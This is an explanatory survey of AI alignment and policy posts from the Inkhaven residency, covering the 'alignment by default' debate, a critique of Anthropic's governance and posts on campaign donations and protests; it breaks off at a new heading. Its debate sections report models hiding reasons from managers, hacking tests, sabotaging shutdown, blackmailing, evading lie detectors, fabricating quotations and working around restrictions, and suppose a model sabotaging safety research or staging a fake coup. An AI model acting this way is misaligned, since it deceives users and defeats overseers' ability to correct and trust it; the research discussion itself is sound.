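# What Inkhaven's Writers Published on AI Alignment, Safety and Forecasting

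## What Inkhaven is and who wrote about AI there

Inkhaven is a writing residency in Berkeley, California. Each participant, called a resident, must publish a blog post of at least 500 words every day for about a month, and anyone who misses a day has to leave. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, hosts the residency at Lighthaven, its campus and conference venue. The first run, or cohort, took place in November 2025 and the second in April 2026. A third began on 10 November 2026 and ends on 11 December.

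Most of what the residents write isn't about AI. But much of the public argument about the dangers of AI takes place on LessWrong, and several people who study those dangers professionally have spent part of their month at Inkhaven writing down their views.

### The rule and the reasons for it

Ben Pace of Lightcone explained the idea in the announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency* (2025). He thought many talented people were not putting in the practice that good essays take, except in forms shaped for social media. He had also watched fellowships run for months or years with very little public output, and believed their members would have contributed more by regularly blogging about their ideas. A daily deadline makes residents practice and makes success easy to check. Pace borrowed the format partly from National Novel Writing Month, in which people try to draft a novel in November. He didn't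 expect a great post every day, and suggested that some residents write a quick one and spend the rest of the day on something more ambitious.

One commenter on the announcement predicted that the format would mostly help people who already had plenty of ideas, and do little for anyone trying to form new ones, because daily publishing rewards whatever is already easy to explain. The first cohort's feedback fits that prediction fairly well. In *A statistical analysis of Inkhaven* (2025), Pace found that 36 residents reported solid growth on most of the measures he asked about, except idea generation and articulation. When he asked one resident about this, they said they had come with plenty of ideas and wanted to write them up. The AI posts therefore probably set out views their writers had held for some time, not research done during the month.

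Residents also wrote their posts quickly. Ten days into the first cohort, 24 of the 35 residents who answered a question about finished posts in reserve said they had none, and about a fifth of all posts so far had gone out after 11 p.m.

Residents pay to take part. Scene Wiki's *Inkhaven* reproduces notices to readers from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and regularly advises at the residency. The first cohort cost $2,000 for the programme alone, $3,500 with housing and $4,700 with housing and meals, and a resident who missed a day would get no refund. About half of that cohort received some financial aid. A commenter from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, worried that a fee would favour people who were already financially secure, and offered to sponsor a few bloggers interested in topics such as the funding of AI safety work. Pace agreed that the fee selects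 a little for wealth, but still preferred it because people who pay for a service they use have every reason to complain if it is bad.

### The three cohorts

The first cohort had 41 residents, and all of them completed the thirty days. They published 1,230 posts, all of full length except one of about 300 words, by a resident who wanted to try breaking the length rule on his last day.

More than twenty established writers visited during the month to read drafts and give classes. These contributing writers could also post, but the rule did not apply to them. They included Alexander, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pace thought afterwards that he had never made good use of them, and counted this among his main regrets. Residents rated the format of thirty posts in thirty days 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7. This was lower than the average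 of 8 that Alexander reported for the programme as a whole. By the time Lightcone announced the second cohort, 30 of the 41 residents had kept submitting posts after the residency ended, at about one a week each.

The second cohort was larger, though nobody seems to have an exact figure. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026), from a science blog whose writers have advised at Inkhaven, put it at about 55 residents and explained that some staff members were more or less residents too. The organisers later said that a cohort of 40 would be ten fewer, which implies about 50. Only one person missed a deadline. WordPress.com sponsored the month, and the residents wrote more than 1,500 posts totalling more than 800,000 words. Taken at face value, these lower bounds come to about 530 words a post, barely above the minimum. Signore Galilei's *Going Back* (2026), by a returning member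 of the first cohort, describes the new residents as louder, closer to the deadline with their posts and "a bit less rationalist". Rationalists here are the community that grew up around LessWrong and its interest in how to reason well.

Pace was leaning against holding a third cohort. Vishal Prasad, a resident in both earlier ones, urged Lightcone to go ahead and ended up running it, with Pace as creative director. Before it began, Prasad attended plzdontkillus, a separate video programme in the summer of 2026. He planned for about 40 residents and received many more applications than before, so he could be more selective. The cohort has six days left, so there is no completion figure yet.

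### Alignment, AI risk and LessWrong

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend or, on a stricter definition, what is actually good. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, and its capability then makes it more harmful.

People at Inkhaven mostly use "AI risk" to mean the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, are among those who signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks reducing this risk alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that has warned about advanced AI for many years. They argue that extinction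 is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's understanding and methods.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by evhub, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned and explains why its author is still very worried about future ones. The essay began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic. It isn't an Inkhaven post, but it appeared on LessWrong on 27 November 2025, in the last week of Inkhaven's first cohort, and gives a fair idea of what the forum's readers were arguing about that month.

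LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. evhub's essay reached 416 karma and drew 100 comments. The median karma that November for posts by people outside the residency was 13, according to *Metric-haven (quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong)* (2025). Karma measures how much the forum's readers liked a post. It is weak evidence that the post is right, especially on AI risk, where those readers are much more worried than most people.

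Pace told applicants that nobody expected them to post on LessWrong. He wasn't sure the site was ready for another thirty posts a day, and he wanted residents to try styles and subjects that would not suit it. Roughly as he had guessed, most writers published on Substack, a newsletter platform, and only a handful posted to LessWrong daily. Even so, the forum's monthly total rose from 477 posts to 749, an increase of 57%. *Metric-haven* attributes the rise to 21 people with an official part in Inkhaven and three imitators. The forum's own team wrote 21% of the words that Inkhaven brought to the site.

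The extra 272 posts equal less than a quarter of what the 41 residents published that month. The rest have no karma scores, and an AI post on a personal blog could easily be as good as a well-known LessWrong post yet leave almost no record of how readers received it.

A post with Inkhaven in its title or tags is not necessarily by a resident. A parallel challenge called Halfhaven ran online in the autumn of 2025, and some people blog along at home. Lorxus (2026), in *Lorxus Does Budget Inkhaven For a Third Time*, was still doing so on 2 December 2026, posting weekly batches to LessWrong under a tag for "Inkhaven-like posts".

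### The people who wrote about AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, was a resident in the first cohort. He used to be a researcher at MIRI and has since turned to human enhancement. Another resident, Michael Dickens, writes mainly about charitable giving and how to do the most good with it. Both already had established blogs when they arrived. Dickens once published ten posts in a day. His November posts included pieces on alignment and on whether protests work, and a fact-check concerning Alex Bores, a New York politician who has sponsored AI legislation.

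Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Simon Lermen and Shoshannah Tekofsky also wrote in November 2025. Garriga-Alonso works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and has been a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI. Lermen is a safety researcher who helped to show in 2023 that a small amount of extra training could remove the safeguards from one of Meta's openly released models. Tekofsky has written about the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue goals together on their own computers. The organisers credit LessWrong posts by all three to Inkhaven, but the three were not necessarily residents, since visitors and staff also posted. Pace himself wrote on twenty consecutive days.

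Other AI researchers were around but did not necessarily write much about AI. Lydia Nottingham's *Inkhaven Bucket List* includes reading more of Abram Demski's posts, discussing language models' preferences with Daniel Paleka, and taking notes while Alex Altair worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for something to pursue goals. Robert Miles, known for YouTube videos explaining AI safety, contributed a piece that a fellow writer remembered mostly for being funny.

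The best-known AI writers in the second cohort were Katja Grace and Lawrence Chan. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which surveys machine-learning researchers about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. Chan has worked at METR, which measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete. *Ranking inkhaven bloggers* (2026), a league table made by a resident in mid-April, lists thirteen posts for each of them, the same number as for most of the others. In his highest-ranked post, Chan argues that the field is running out of tests hard enough to establish an upper limit on what AI can do. The table also includes Sean Herrington, whose highest-ranked post was an April Fool's piece about general intelligence hitting a wall, and the pseudonymous blog Against Moloch, which follows AI news. Benjamin Sturgeon, who has studied whether AI assistants support or erode users' control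 over their own decisions, also wrote about AI.

### Which posts stand out

Nobody could read everything, though Prasad came closest, reading an estimated 80% of the first cohort's output. Identifying the notable AI posts therefore means relying on other people's selections, each of which is biased in its own way.

For posts that reached LessWrong, karma and comment counts are the most informative measures. The residency's website also features about thirty essays from the first cohort, chosen because they did well on LessWrong or the technology forum Hacker News, or because residents voted for them. Using both karma and the featured list counts popularity twice, because posts with high karma are more likely to be featured.

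Two reading lists from the first cohort cover some of what was published elsewhere. Ozy Brennan, a contributing writer, says in *Inkhaven Blog Recommendations* that the list includes only writers who had sent Brennan a draft, had come recommended or were already friends of the blog. Linch Zhang, a resident, followed with *Inkhaven Recommendations*, broadly agreeing with Brennan's taste and adding more posts. Zhang's additions are more useful for AI, and include Garriga-Alonso on how cultural norms affect AI releases and Dickens's argument that alignment is a "meta-one-shot". Zhang had read Brennan's list first, so their agreement on a post is not really independent. Neither list covers 2026, when the complaints about quality grew louder.

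AI was a small part of the writing on these lists. Looking back on the first cohort, the organisers named AI alignment alongside history, economics, mathematics, health advice, romance, parody and about a dozen other kinds of writing. Brennan recommended about thirty posts, and judging by their descriptions, only one, Benson-Tilsen's case against passing on text written by language models, was mainly about AI. Slime Mold Time Mold picked twenty favourites from April 2026, on subjects from apple cultivars to Havana syndrome, and none of the titles mentions AI. These are personal selections and nobody has published a proper count, so we can't work out what percentage of the residency's posts were about AI.

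## November 2025: the debate on whether alignment will happen by default

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who was working at FAR.AI, presented an unusual view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) and asked LessWrong's readers to criticize it. He argued that today's training methods already produce AI that does what its developers intend and, with ordinary improvements, will probably be enough for much more capable AI too. He was fairly convinced of this but not certain, and described the post as a bit ranty.

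### The case for optimism

Garriga-Alonso was arguing against an older theory, in which developers can't reward good behaviour directly, so they reward a measurable stand-in for it, and with enough of this training a system learns to value things that humans don't. If so, more of this training should make models worse. But as companies kept adding reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, Garriga-Alonso saw the models become both smarter and better at following their developers' intentions. He compared them to a brilliant and slightly naive twelve-year-old.

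His first example was an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. GPT-4 played a trading agent at a struggling firm. One colleague tipped it off about a coming merger but warned about insider trading, and another told the model that everyone was counting on it. The model bought the shares and then hid its reason from its manager. Garriga-Alonso thought it had simply inferred what its bosses wanted, including that they would rather not be told. Apollo also found that standing instructions strongly discouraging the misbehaviour cut it to nearly 0%, while instructions strongly encouraging it raised it to nearly 100%.

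He quoted that result correctly, but it shows only that GPT-4 obeyed a clear prohibition in this setting, which is a narrower claim than his. The worry about more capable systems is mostly about behavior that developers haven't thought of and so can't prohibit.

He also thought reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's measure of success without doing the task, was much rarer than the older theory predicts. It seemed to him to become less common with each release, and he thought models would admit to it when asked. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which learning to cheat made a model misbehave in other ways, but less so if the researchers had told it that cheating was allowed. He took this to mean that the other misbehavior comes from the model coming to see itself as bad.

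Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it. Garriga-Alonso said nobody had ever found a model planning world takeover in one. One objection is that current models are too weak for such a plan to make sense. He answered that they are also too weak to hide one, unless their training teaches them to, and that their training data includes plenty of stories about AI takeover. He thought some trace would have turned up if they were inclined to attempt it.

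Finally, he argued that an aligned model can help supervise the next one, which will be only a little smarter. For most of its training, the new model will be less capable than its supervisor, so developers can settle its values early. In the comments he framed this as a proof by induction, in which the current generation is aligned and each generation can align the next, so every later one will be aligned. He immediately admitted that the real process might be unstable, but he hoped that models learn such a rich idea of goodness from human writing that a roughly good one will tend to make its successor better.

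### The two FAR.AI papers

Garriga-Alonso supported the post with two papers by his colleagues, and his account of both is too favourable.

He wrote that training against lie detectors had cut a model's lies from 25% to 5%, and marvelled that the detector had kept working throughout training without an update. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report much more mixed results in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and used 5% of them to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector then helped to label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1, so the simulated labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. With these scores, a model that lies indiscriminately does better than an honest one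 only if the detector misses more than two thirds of its lies, but a model that learns *which* lies go undetected can do better even when the detector misses fewer.

The outcome depended on the training method. In direct preference optimisation, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and has little chance to explore, and deception stayed below 25% with detectors of realistic accuracy. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Some models trained this way learned to evade the detector while deceiving more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The starting models had already had some honesty training, which probably helped.

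In Cundy and Gleave's summary, 25% is a ceiling for one method, not a baseline that the detector improved on. The worst failures came from reinforcement learning, which Garriga-Alonso thought the detector had withstood.

The other paper concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Garriga-Alonso expected these to fade as models became more capable, and called the evidence so far "basically a wash". He quoted a summary from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), but cut the clause where they report that larger models use computing power less efficiently when learning to resist attacks. Larger models do need fewer examples to learn this. But at every size studied, if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. That advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually win. This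 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters and most tests were simple classification tasks, such as spotting spam.

### Lies, hallucinations and a PDF

Garriga-Alonso wrote that it is really difficult to make AI dishonest just by prompting it. This baffled one commenter, who said models lied to them every day by inventing quotations, citing search results that didn't support their claims, and disabling software tests instead of fixing the problem. Another commenter reported almost the opposite experience and thought most false statements by models weren't lies, since a liar knows the truth and conceals it.

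As an example, the first commenter described giving ChatGPT a large PDF and asking for quotations from it. It supplied some that suited the request very well but weren't in the document. When the commenter told it to provide actual quotations, it made up more.

Garriga-Alonso downloaded the same file and tried the same prompt. The free version of ChatGPT immediately said it couldn't read the document, which was a scan without machine-readable text. The paid version gave one very short, genuine quotation and disclosed the problem only when he asked for something longer. He then selected a version that reasons at length. Its chain of thought showed that it had found the article's text online and quoted from that. When he asked for more, it tried to convert the scanned pages into text, failed, and searched the web again. Its quotations were real, but it never mentioned that it couldn't read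 the file.

He called the original behaviour a hallucination, a failure of reliability, though he granted that it changed his view a little. The commenter who had supplied the PDF disagreed. He or she argued that the invented quotations were just what a user would want, and just what training would reward if they were real, and that the model had probably registered that it couldn't read the file. Someone replied that a model inventing a weather report will naturally produce something that looks like one, so convincing content is no evidence of an intent to deceive.

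Both explanations fit the transcript. The chain of thought behind the original answer might have shown which was right, but nobody in the discussion had it. The distinction matters to whether alignment will happen by default because hallucinations should become rarer as models improve, whereas deliberate lies might only become harder to catch. Boaz Barak of OpenAI agreed that the model should have warned the user, and said that getting models to report honestly on their own work was a longer-term effort that patches wouldn't complete. Another commenter cited the AI Village study, which Tekofsky wrote about that month, as a sign that models' falsehoods tend to be self-serving. In 2026, a reader of Redwood Research's blog was still asking how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it.

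The critics had stronger evidence from coding. A commenter quoted Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, which found that the model hacked impossible tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt told it not to write code just for the tests and to say if a task was infeasible. The rate on impossible tasks can't be used to estimate the rate in everyday work. But it does count against the lesson Garriga-Alonso drew from the insider-trading experiment, because the rate stayed far above zero despite an explicit instruction.

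### Why a more capable model might behave differently

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen addressed why models that had never thought about takeover would start to. His answer was instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals all give an agent reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. Similarly, a chess program starts steering towards good endgames only once it is strong enough to work out which ones are good, and anyone could have predicted this beforehand.

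Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would talk constantly about winning. Language models can talk, and their training data includes explanations of instrumental convergence, so Garriga-Alonso argued that they should at least be considering it by now. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had a great deal of stored knowledge but did little of the fresh reasoning that would lead a system to seek power on its own account. Both thought there was probably some threshold of capability, but they disagreed about whether models had passed it. Another commenter objected that Garriga-Alonso's reasoning would rule out any clever behaviour that current models lack.

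Someone else pointed out that models had already evaded shutdown in tests, and Garriga-Alonso went through some of the experiments. He found one headline result unconvincing because the prompt didn't indicate that the model was running on the machine to be shut down. But in a clearer version, Grok 4 sabotaged the shutdown almost every time, and some other models did so in about 40% of cases. He accepted that this was meaningful resistance but noted that several newer models never attempted it. He also thought it was pretty bad that some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. He conceded that alignment might be hard after all if developers had to find and fix every such case one by one.

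He made a larger concession to a commenter named William, who worried that a model's idea of kindness could match ours in ordinary situations but differ from ours under extreme optimisation. Garriga-Alonso agreed that a superintelligence with current models' understanding of human values would kill us. But he expected that understanding to improve along with intelligence, so his case depends almost entirely on the succession argument.

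Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub and whose own essay appeared that same week, disputed the induction in the comments. He argued that a misaligned model doesn't need to overpower anyone if it is helping to design its successor. It can sabotage the safety research, align the successor to itself and leave the rest to that more capable system. He also argued that the gap between generations keeps growing because progress is exponential. Another commenter objected that this depends on the unit of measurement. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but ratings from head-to-head comparisons have risen roughly linearly. Neither measures how well one model can supervise the next, which is what the induction depends on. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

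### Lermen's argument that there may be only one chance

Simon Lermen also objected at length in the comments, and the two then recorded a debate, *Will We Get Alignment by Default?* Lermen was a resident, and in *I finished Inkhaven* he describes recording conversations at Lighthaven in addition to writing his thirty posts.

Lermen divides the future into a safe period and a dangerous one. At present a misaligned model can't kill everyone, so its developers can study what went wrong and try again. In a future where AI does all the physical and mental work, it plainly could. Somewhere in between, the safeguards will face a system able to defeat them, and they have to hold the first time, since nobody gets to learn from a successful takeover. Progress can be perfectly gradual and still cross that line. (Michael Dickens's "AI alignment is a meta-one-shot", from the same month, makes a related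 case.)

Garriga-Alonso and Lermen drew opposite lessons from the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Garriga-Alonso compared it to a bridge collapse, after which engineers build the next bridge better. Lermen argued that if a model that bad had appeared in the dangerous period, we would already be dead.

Lermen also doubted that current tests reveal much about later systems. He argued that a model that trades on inside information in an elaborate fictional scenario is more or less playing a role. In his view, a model that understood its real situation would know what the researchers were looking for, and could even stage a failed coup to influence their conclusions.

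Garriga-Alonso's main answer was that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because training one costs too much, models improve too slowly during training, and overall progress has been too smooth. Older models and rival systems will be available to monitor it. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that one AI will suddenly overpower the world. It is weaker if many systems share a flaw because developers trained them in similar ways, or if Hubinger is right that the failure passes unnoticed from one generation of models to the next. One listener still mostly disagreed with Garriga-Alonso after the debate, but gave his view more than a 20% chance of being right and a slightly weaker version more than 40%.

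### After the debate

Garriga-Alonso acted on his conclusion by leaving his AI safety job in December 2025. He told the news site Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Others had also become more hopeful. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still on "easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman.

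Garriga-Alonso still proposes alignment research, and his position is narrower and easier to defend than the title of his November post. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his mentor page at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he calls the alignment of current models basically solved but lists two open problems for future ones. Heavy training on outcomes alone might undo their good behaviour, and so might continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after release. He proposes to reproduce both problems in experiments. One project would train a model in a faulty programming environment that rewards cheating, and test whether giving the model some choice over its training data stops it from learning to cheat.

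Lermen became more pessimistic, writing in 2026 that models were still easy to jailbreak and still cheated massively on tests, so even the supposedly easy parts of alignment looked unsolved. In September 2026, a reader returned to Garriga-Alonso's post to say it had not aged well.

### How the claims stand in December 2026

That verdict is too harsh about reward hacking. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan compared how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Current methods can evidently make cheating rare, as Garriga-Alonso expected, but not by default in any strong sense, since the rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold. These figures describe a single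 moment and aren't comparable with the 35% for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test.

Garriga-Alonso also claimed that models get better at following developers' intentions as they become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company dropped a planned October release after the model fell short in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Still, OpenAI noticed the problem, held the model back and released a better one, much as Garriga-Alonso said would happen.

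Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is harder to reconcile with his account. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. People have to notice mistakes to learn from them, and here they were slow to do so even though the model was working for its own developer.

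None of these episodes involved a plan to take power, so they do not contradict Garriga-Alonso's claim about visible reasoning. But commenters had warned in 2025 that models were increasingly recognising tests, and that later designs might reason without writing anything a person could read. Either would make a clean chain of thought less reassuring. Lermen's claim about a single chance is even harder to check, because he would expect good behaviour before the dangerous period whether or not the safeguards will hold.

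The succession argument is also untested at the capability levels that matter to it. A later commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 5 was less misaligned than Opus 4.8, but that nobody can yet measure progress in alignment and capability on a common scale. A more capable model can do more harm even if it misbehaves slightly less often, so a falling rate of misbehaviour doesn't by itself show that the risk is falling.

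## November 2025: posts on AI companies, politics and the behaviour of AI agents

Mikhail Samin, a resident in the first cohort, doubted that Anthropic would stop building AI if alignment turned out to be hard. He explained why in "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", posted on LessWrong on 28 November 2025. AI companies will probably be the first to see evidence that alignment is hard, and they will have to decide whether to stop.

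Samin says his research is mainly about AI governance, and he believes the world needs the capacity to regulate AI globally. He admitted that on many days that month he had met the daily rule with a post that took about half an hour to write. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wondered whether accusations like this one should come out of such a process. Samin replied that he kept his quick posts on a nearly empty Substack and had published this one when it was ready.

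### Samin's case against Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic justified building powerful models by saying that serious safety research requires them. It also said it would assume alignment might be very hard until it had good evidence otherwise, and would sound the alarm if it did prove very hard. Samin argued that the company had since drifted into an ordinary race. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology, which more or less reverses the burden of proof.

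Samin's best evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The October 2023 version committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions dropped this commitment without mentioning it in the list of changes. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. It removed that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the removal only in a later version, which gave the wrong date for it. Readers can check these charges by comparing the documents.

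Other charges concern what people were told in private. Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern got the same impression from a conversation in 2022. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as an advance on the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Anthropic also had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. When this became public in 2024, a co-founder said some of the agreements had been "unclear" about secrecy. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had been very explicit about it.

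Samin's discussion of legislation concentrated on two bills. California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, warned that New York's RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies with multi-million-dollar fines. The bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for a model. Its author, Alex Bores, publicly called the warning misleading.

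Samin thought the pattern was more damning than any single item. He argued that leaders who were simply learning would sometimes change their minds in favour of stricter limits, but Anthropic's changes consistently made it less constrained. However, he was collecting failures, and a list of any company's failures will be one-sided. His argument would be strong if he had started from a complete list of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic was also the first AI company to adopt a scaling policy, which counts in its favour.

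### The replies from Anthropic and others

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted some of the facts but rejected the framing. He said he had a lot of non-public information that pointed the other way, that several of the quoted people had lied about the company before, and that he had written down the conditions under which he would resign. Other readers complained that he was asking for trust without giving them anything to evaluate. The company's defenders said it had tried to turn SB 1047 from a strong bill with no prospect of passing into a weaker one that could pass; the governor still vetoed it.

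Ngo objected to Samin's method. He agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and thought someone should collect them, but he wanted the company measured against a stated standard, such as the conduct of other AI labs or of companies in general. He also found it hard to tell which of Samin's statements were evidence and which were inference. Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. His criticism applies best to the claims from anonymous sources. For instance, Samin reported that in December 2024 Clark had pressed a congressman, Jay Obernolte, to have federal law override state AI laws. A commenter pointed out that Obernolte might already have been planning this and that Clark might only have been discussing it with him. Samin did correct mistakes, for example by deleting a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after readers pointed out that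 it was someone else's recollection of a conversation.

A commenter who had once worked at MIRI thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest about pushing the frontier or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour, but that pushing it was probably good. Much of the thread didn't separate the question of whether the leaders were trustworthy from the question of whether pushing the frontier was good. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can forgive a company a lot for being more careful than its rivals, while people who think it likely see another company speeding things up. Samin's narrower claim, that outsiders shouldn't take the leadership's assurances at face value, holds however likely catastrophe is.

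Two of Samin's complaints look different a year later. He wrote that it was unclear how much real power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had over the company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), under the company's filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share controlled by the co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. That settles the trust's formal powers, though nobody has yet seen it overrule the founders on safety. Samin also complained that Anthropic didn't openly call for a slowdown. By September 2026, chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic and three competitors, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,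 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

Samin had also criticised Lightcone, his host, in a post that fell to −87 karma. He published it at the start of the residency because he didn't want to use skills learned from Lightcone against it.

### Michael Dickens on Alex Bores

Bores was also running for Congress, in a district that covers much of Manhattan. In October 2025, Eric Neyman had argued in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that giving to Bores's campaign was among the most cost-effective opportunities he had ever come across. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) praised Neyman for publishing a calculation and set out to check it, because people rarely check each other's estimates.

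Neyman's model assumes that donations pay for advertising and advertising brings in votes. If the election isn't close, extra votes don't change the result. If it is close, each one adds roughly the same amount to the chance of winning. The value of a dollar is therefore the chance of a close election, times the chance that one vote decides a close election, times the number of votes a dollar buys. In one version, $300,000 brings in 1,000 votes, which have a 1.6% chance of changing the result. Each vote then costs $300 and has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being decisive. Raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point costs about $190,000.

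One reader estimated the cost of reducing the risk of extinction, which is what these donors care about. The reader used lower figures of $85,000 to $105,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning, and assumed that his victory would cut extinction risk by 0.02 percentage points. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would then cost $4–5 million. The reader had seen $100 million for the same reduction described as a good bet.

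Most of the uncertainty is in that 0.02. Data from past elections can help estimate the cost of a vote, but no data exist on how much one member of Congress reduces the risk of extinction. Even if the figure were ten times too high, though, the donation would still pass the reader's test.

The model also omits the main reason Neyman later gave for donating early, which was that early money made the campaign look strong and helped to consolidate support. He thought this mattered much more than the advertising the money bought. In December he said donations to Bores that month were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities, and he thought waiting until January would nearly halve their value. Checking the advertising model can't show whether he was right about why early money mattered.

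AI became a campaign issue after Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, made Bores a target in November 2025. Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI, because few voters cared about it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* followed in spring 2026, two months before the vote on 23 June. One election result is very weak evidence for or against a model in which $300,000 shifts the odds by less than two percentage points. In September 2026 Dickens addressed the other side's spending, arguing in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, that limits on campaign spending would reduce the risk of extinction, though they might conflict with the US constitution.

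### Do protests work?

In April 2025, Dickens had reviewed the research on protests in *Do Protests Work?* to check an earlier review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab. Özden and Glover had covered many kinds of evidence but said little about the quality of the studies. Dickens kept only the strongest studies, mostly natural experiments that use chance events such as rain, which keeps people away from a march for reasons unrelated to local politics. If places that stayed dry later voted differently from places where it rained, the protests are a plausible cause. He was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts.

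The studies are mainly about very large protests in the United States, but protests against AI companies are small. In "Do Small Protests Work?", published on 4 November, Dickens looked for evidence on whether small protests work. The evidence was weak, though some of it suggested that they win public support. He would expect small protests to work if large ones do, but he saw ways this could be wrong. One activist objected that small protests are the only route to big ones and that the fear of a backlash was baseless. Another reader listed counterexamples, including Hong Kong in 2019 and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. These grew quickly out of a triggering event, although they also relied on existing movements that were ready to mobilise. If large protests depend on such movements, the main value of a small AI protest may be the organisation it leaves behind, which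 studies of votes or opinion polls would not measure.

On 19 November, Dickens moved on to disruptive and violent protests. The best-known evidence on their political effects is the political scientist Omar Wasow's work on Black-led protests in the 1960s. Wasow found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share in nearby counties, while violent ones in 1968 pushed white voters towards the Republicans. In The New Yorker's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020), he said that nonviolent protest had achieved many of the militants' aims without splitting the Democratic coalition.

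Votes aren't the only outcome that matters, though. When researchers in the United States showed descriptions of protests to citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials, violence made people disapprove but also made a policy response more likely. Descriptions are a poor substitute for real protests, and officials who respond to violence may do so by restricting protest. Keeping allies seems more important for AI campaigners, who need support from both parties and from worried people inside the companies. Violence would probably lose them that support. Two days after Dickens's post reached his subscribers, LessWrong readers were discussing a report that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist.

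### Where Dickens gave his own money

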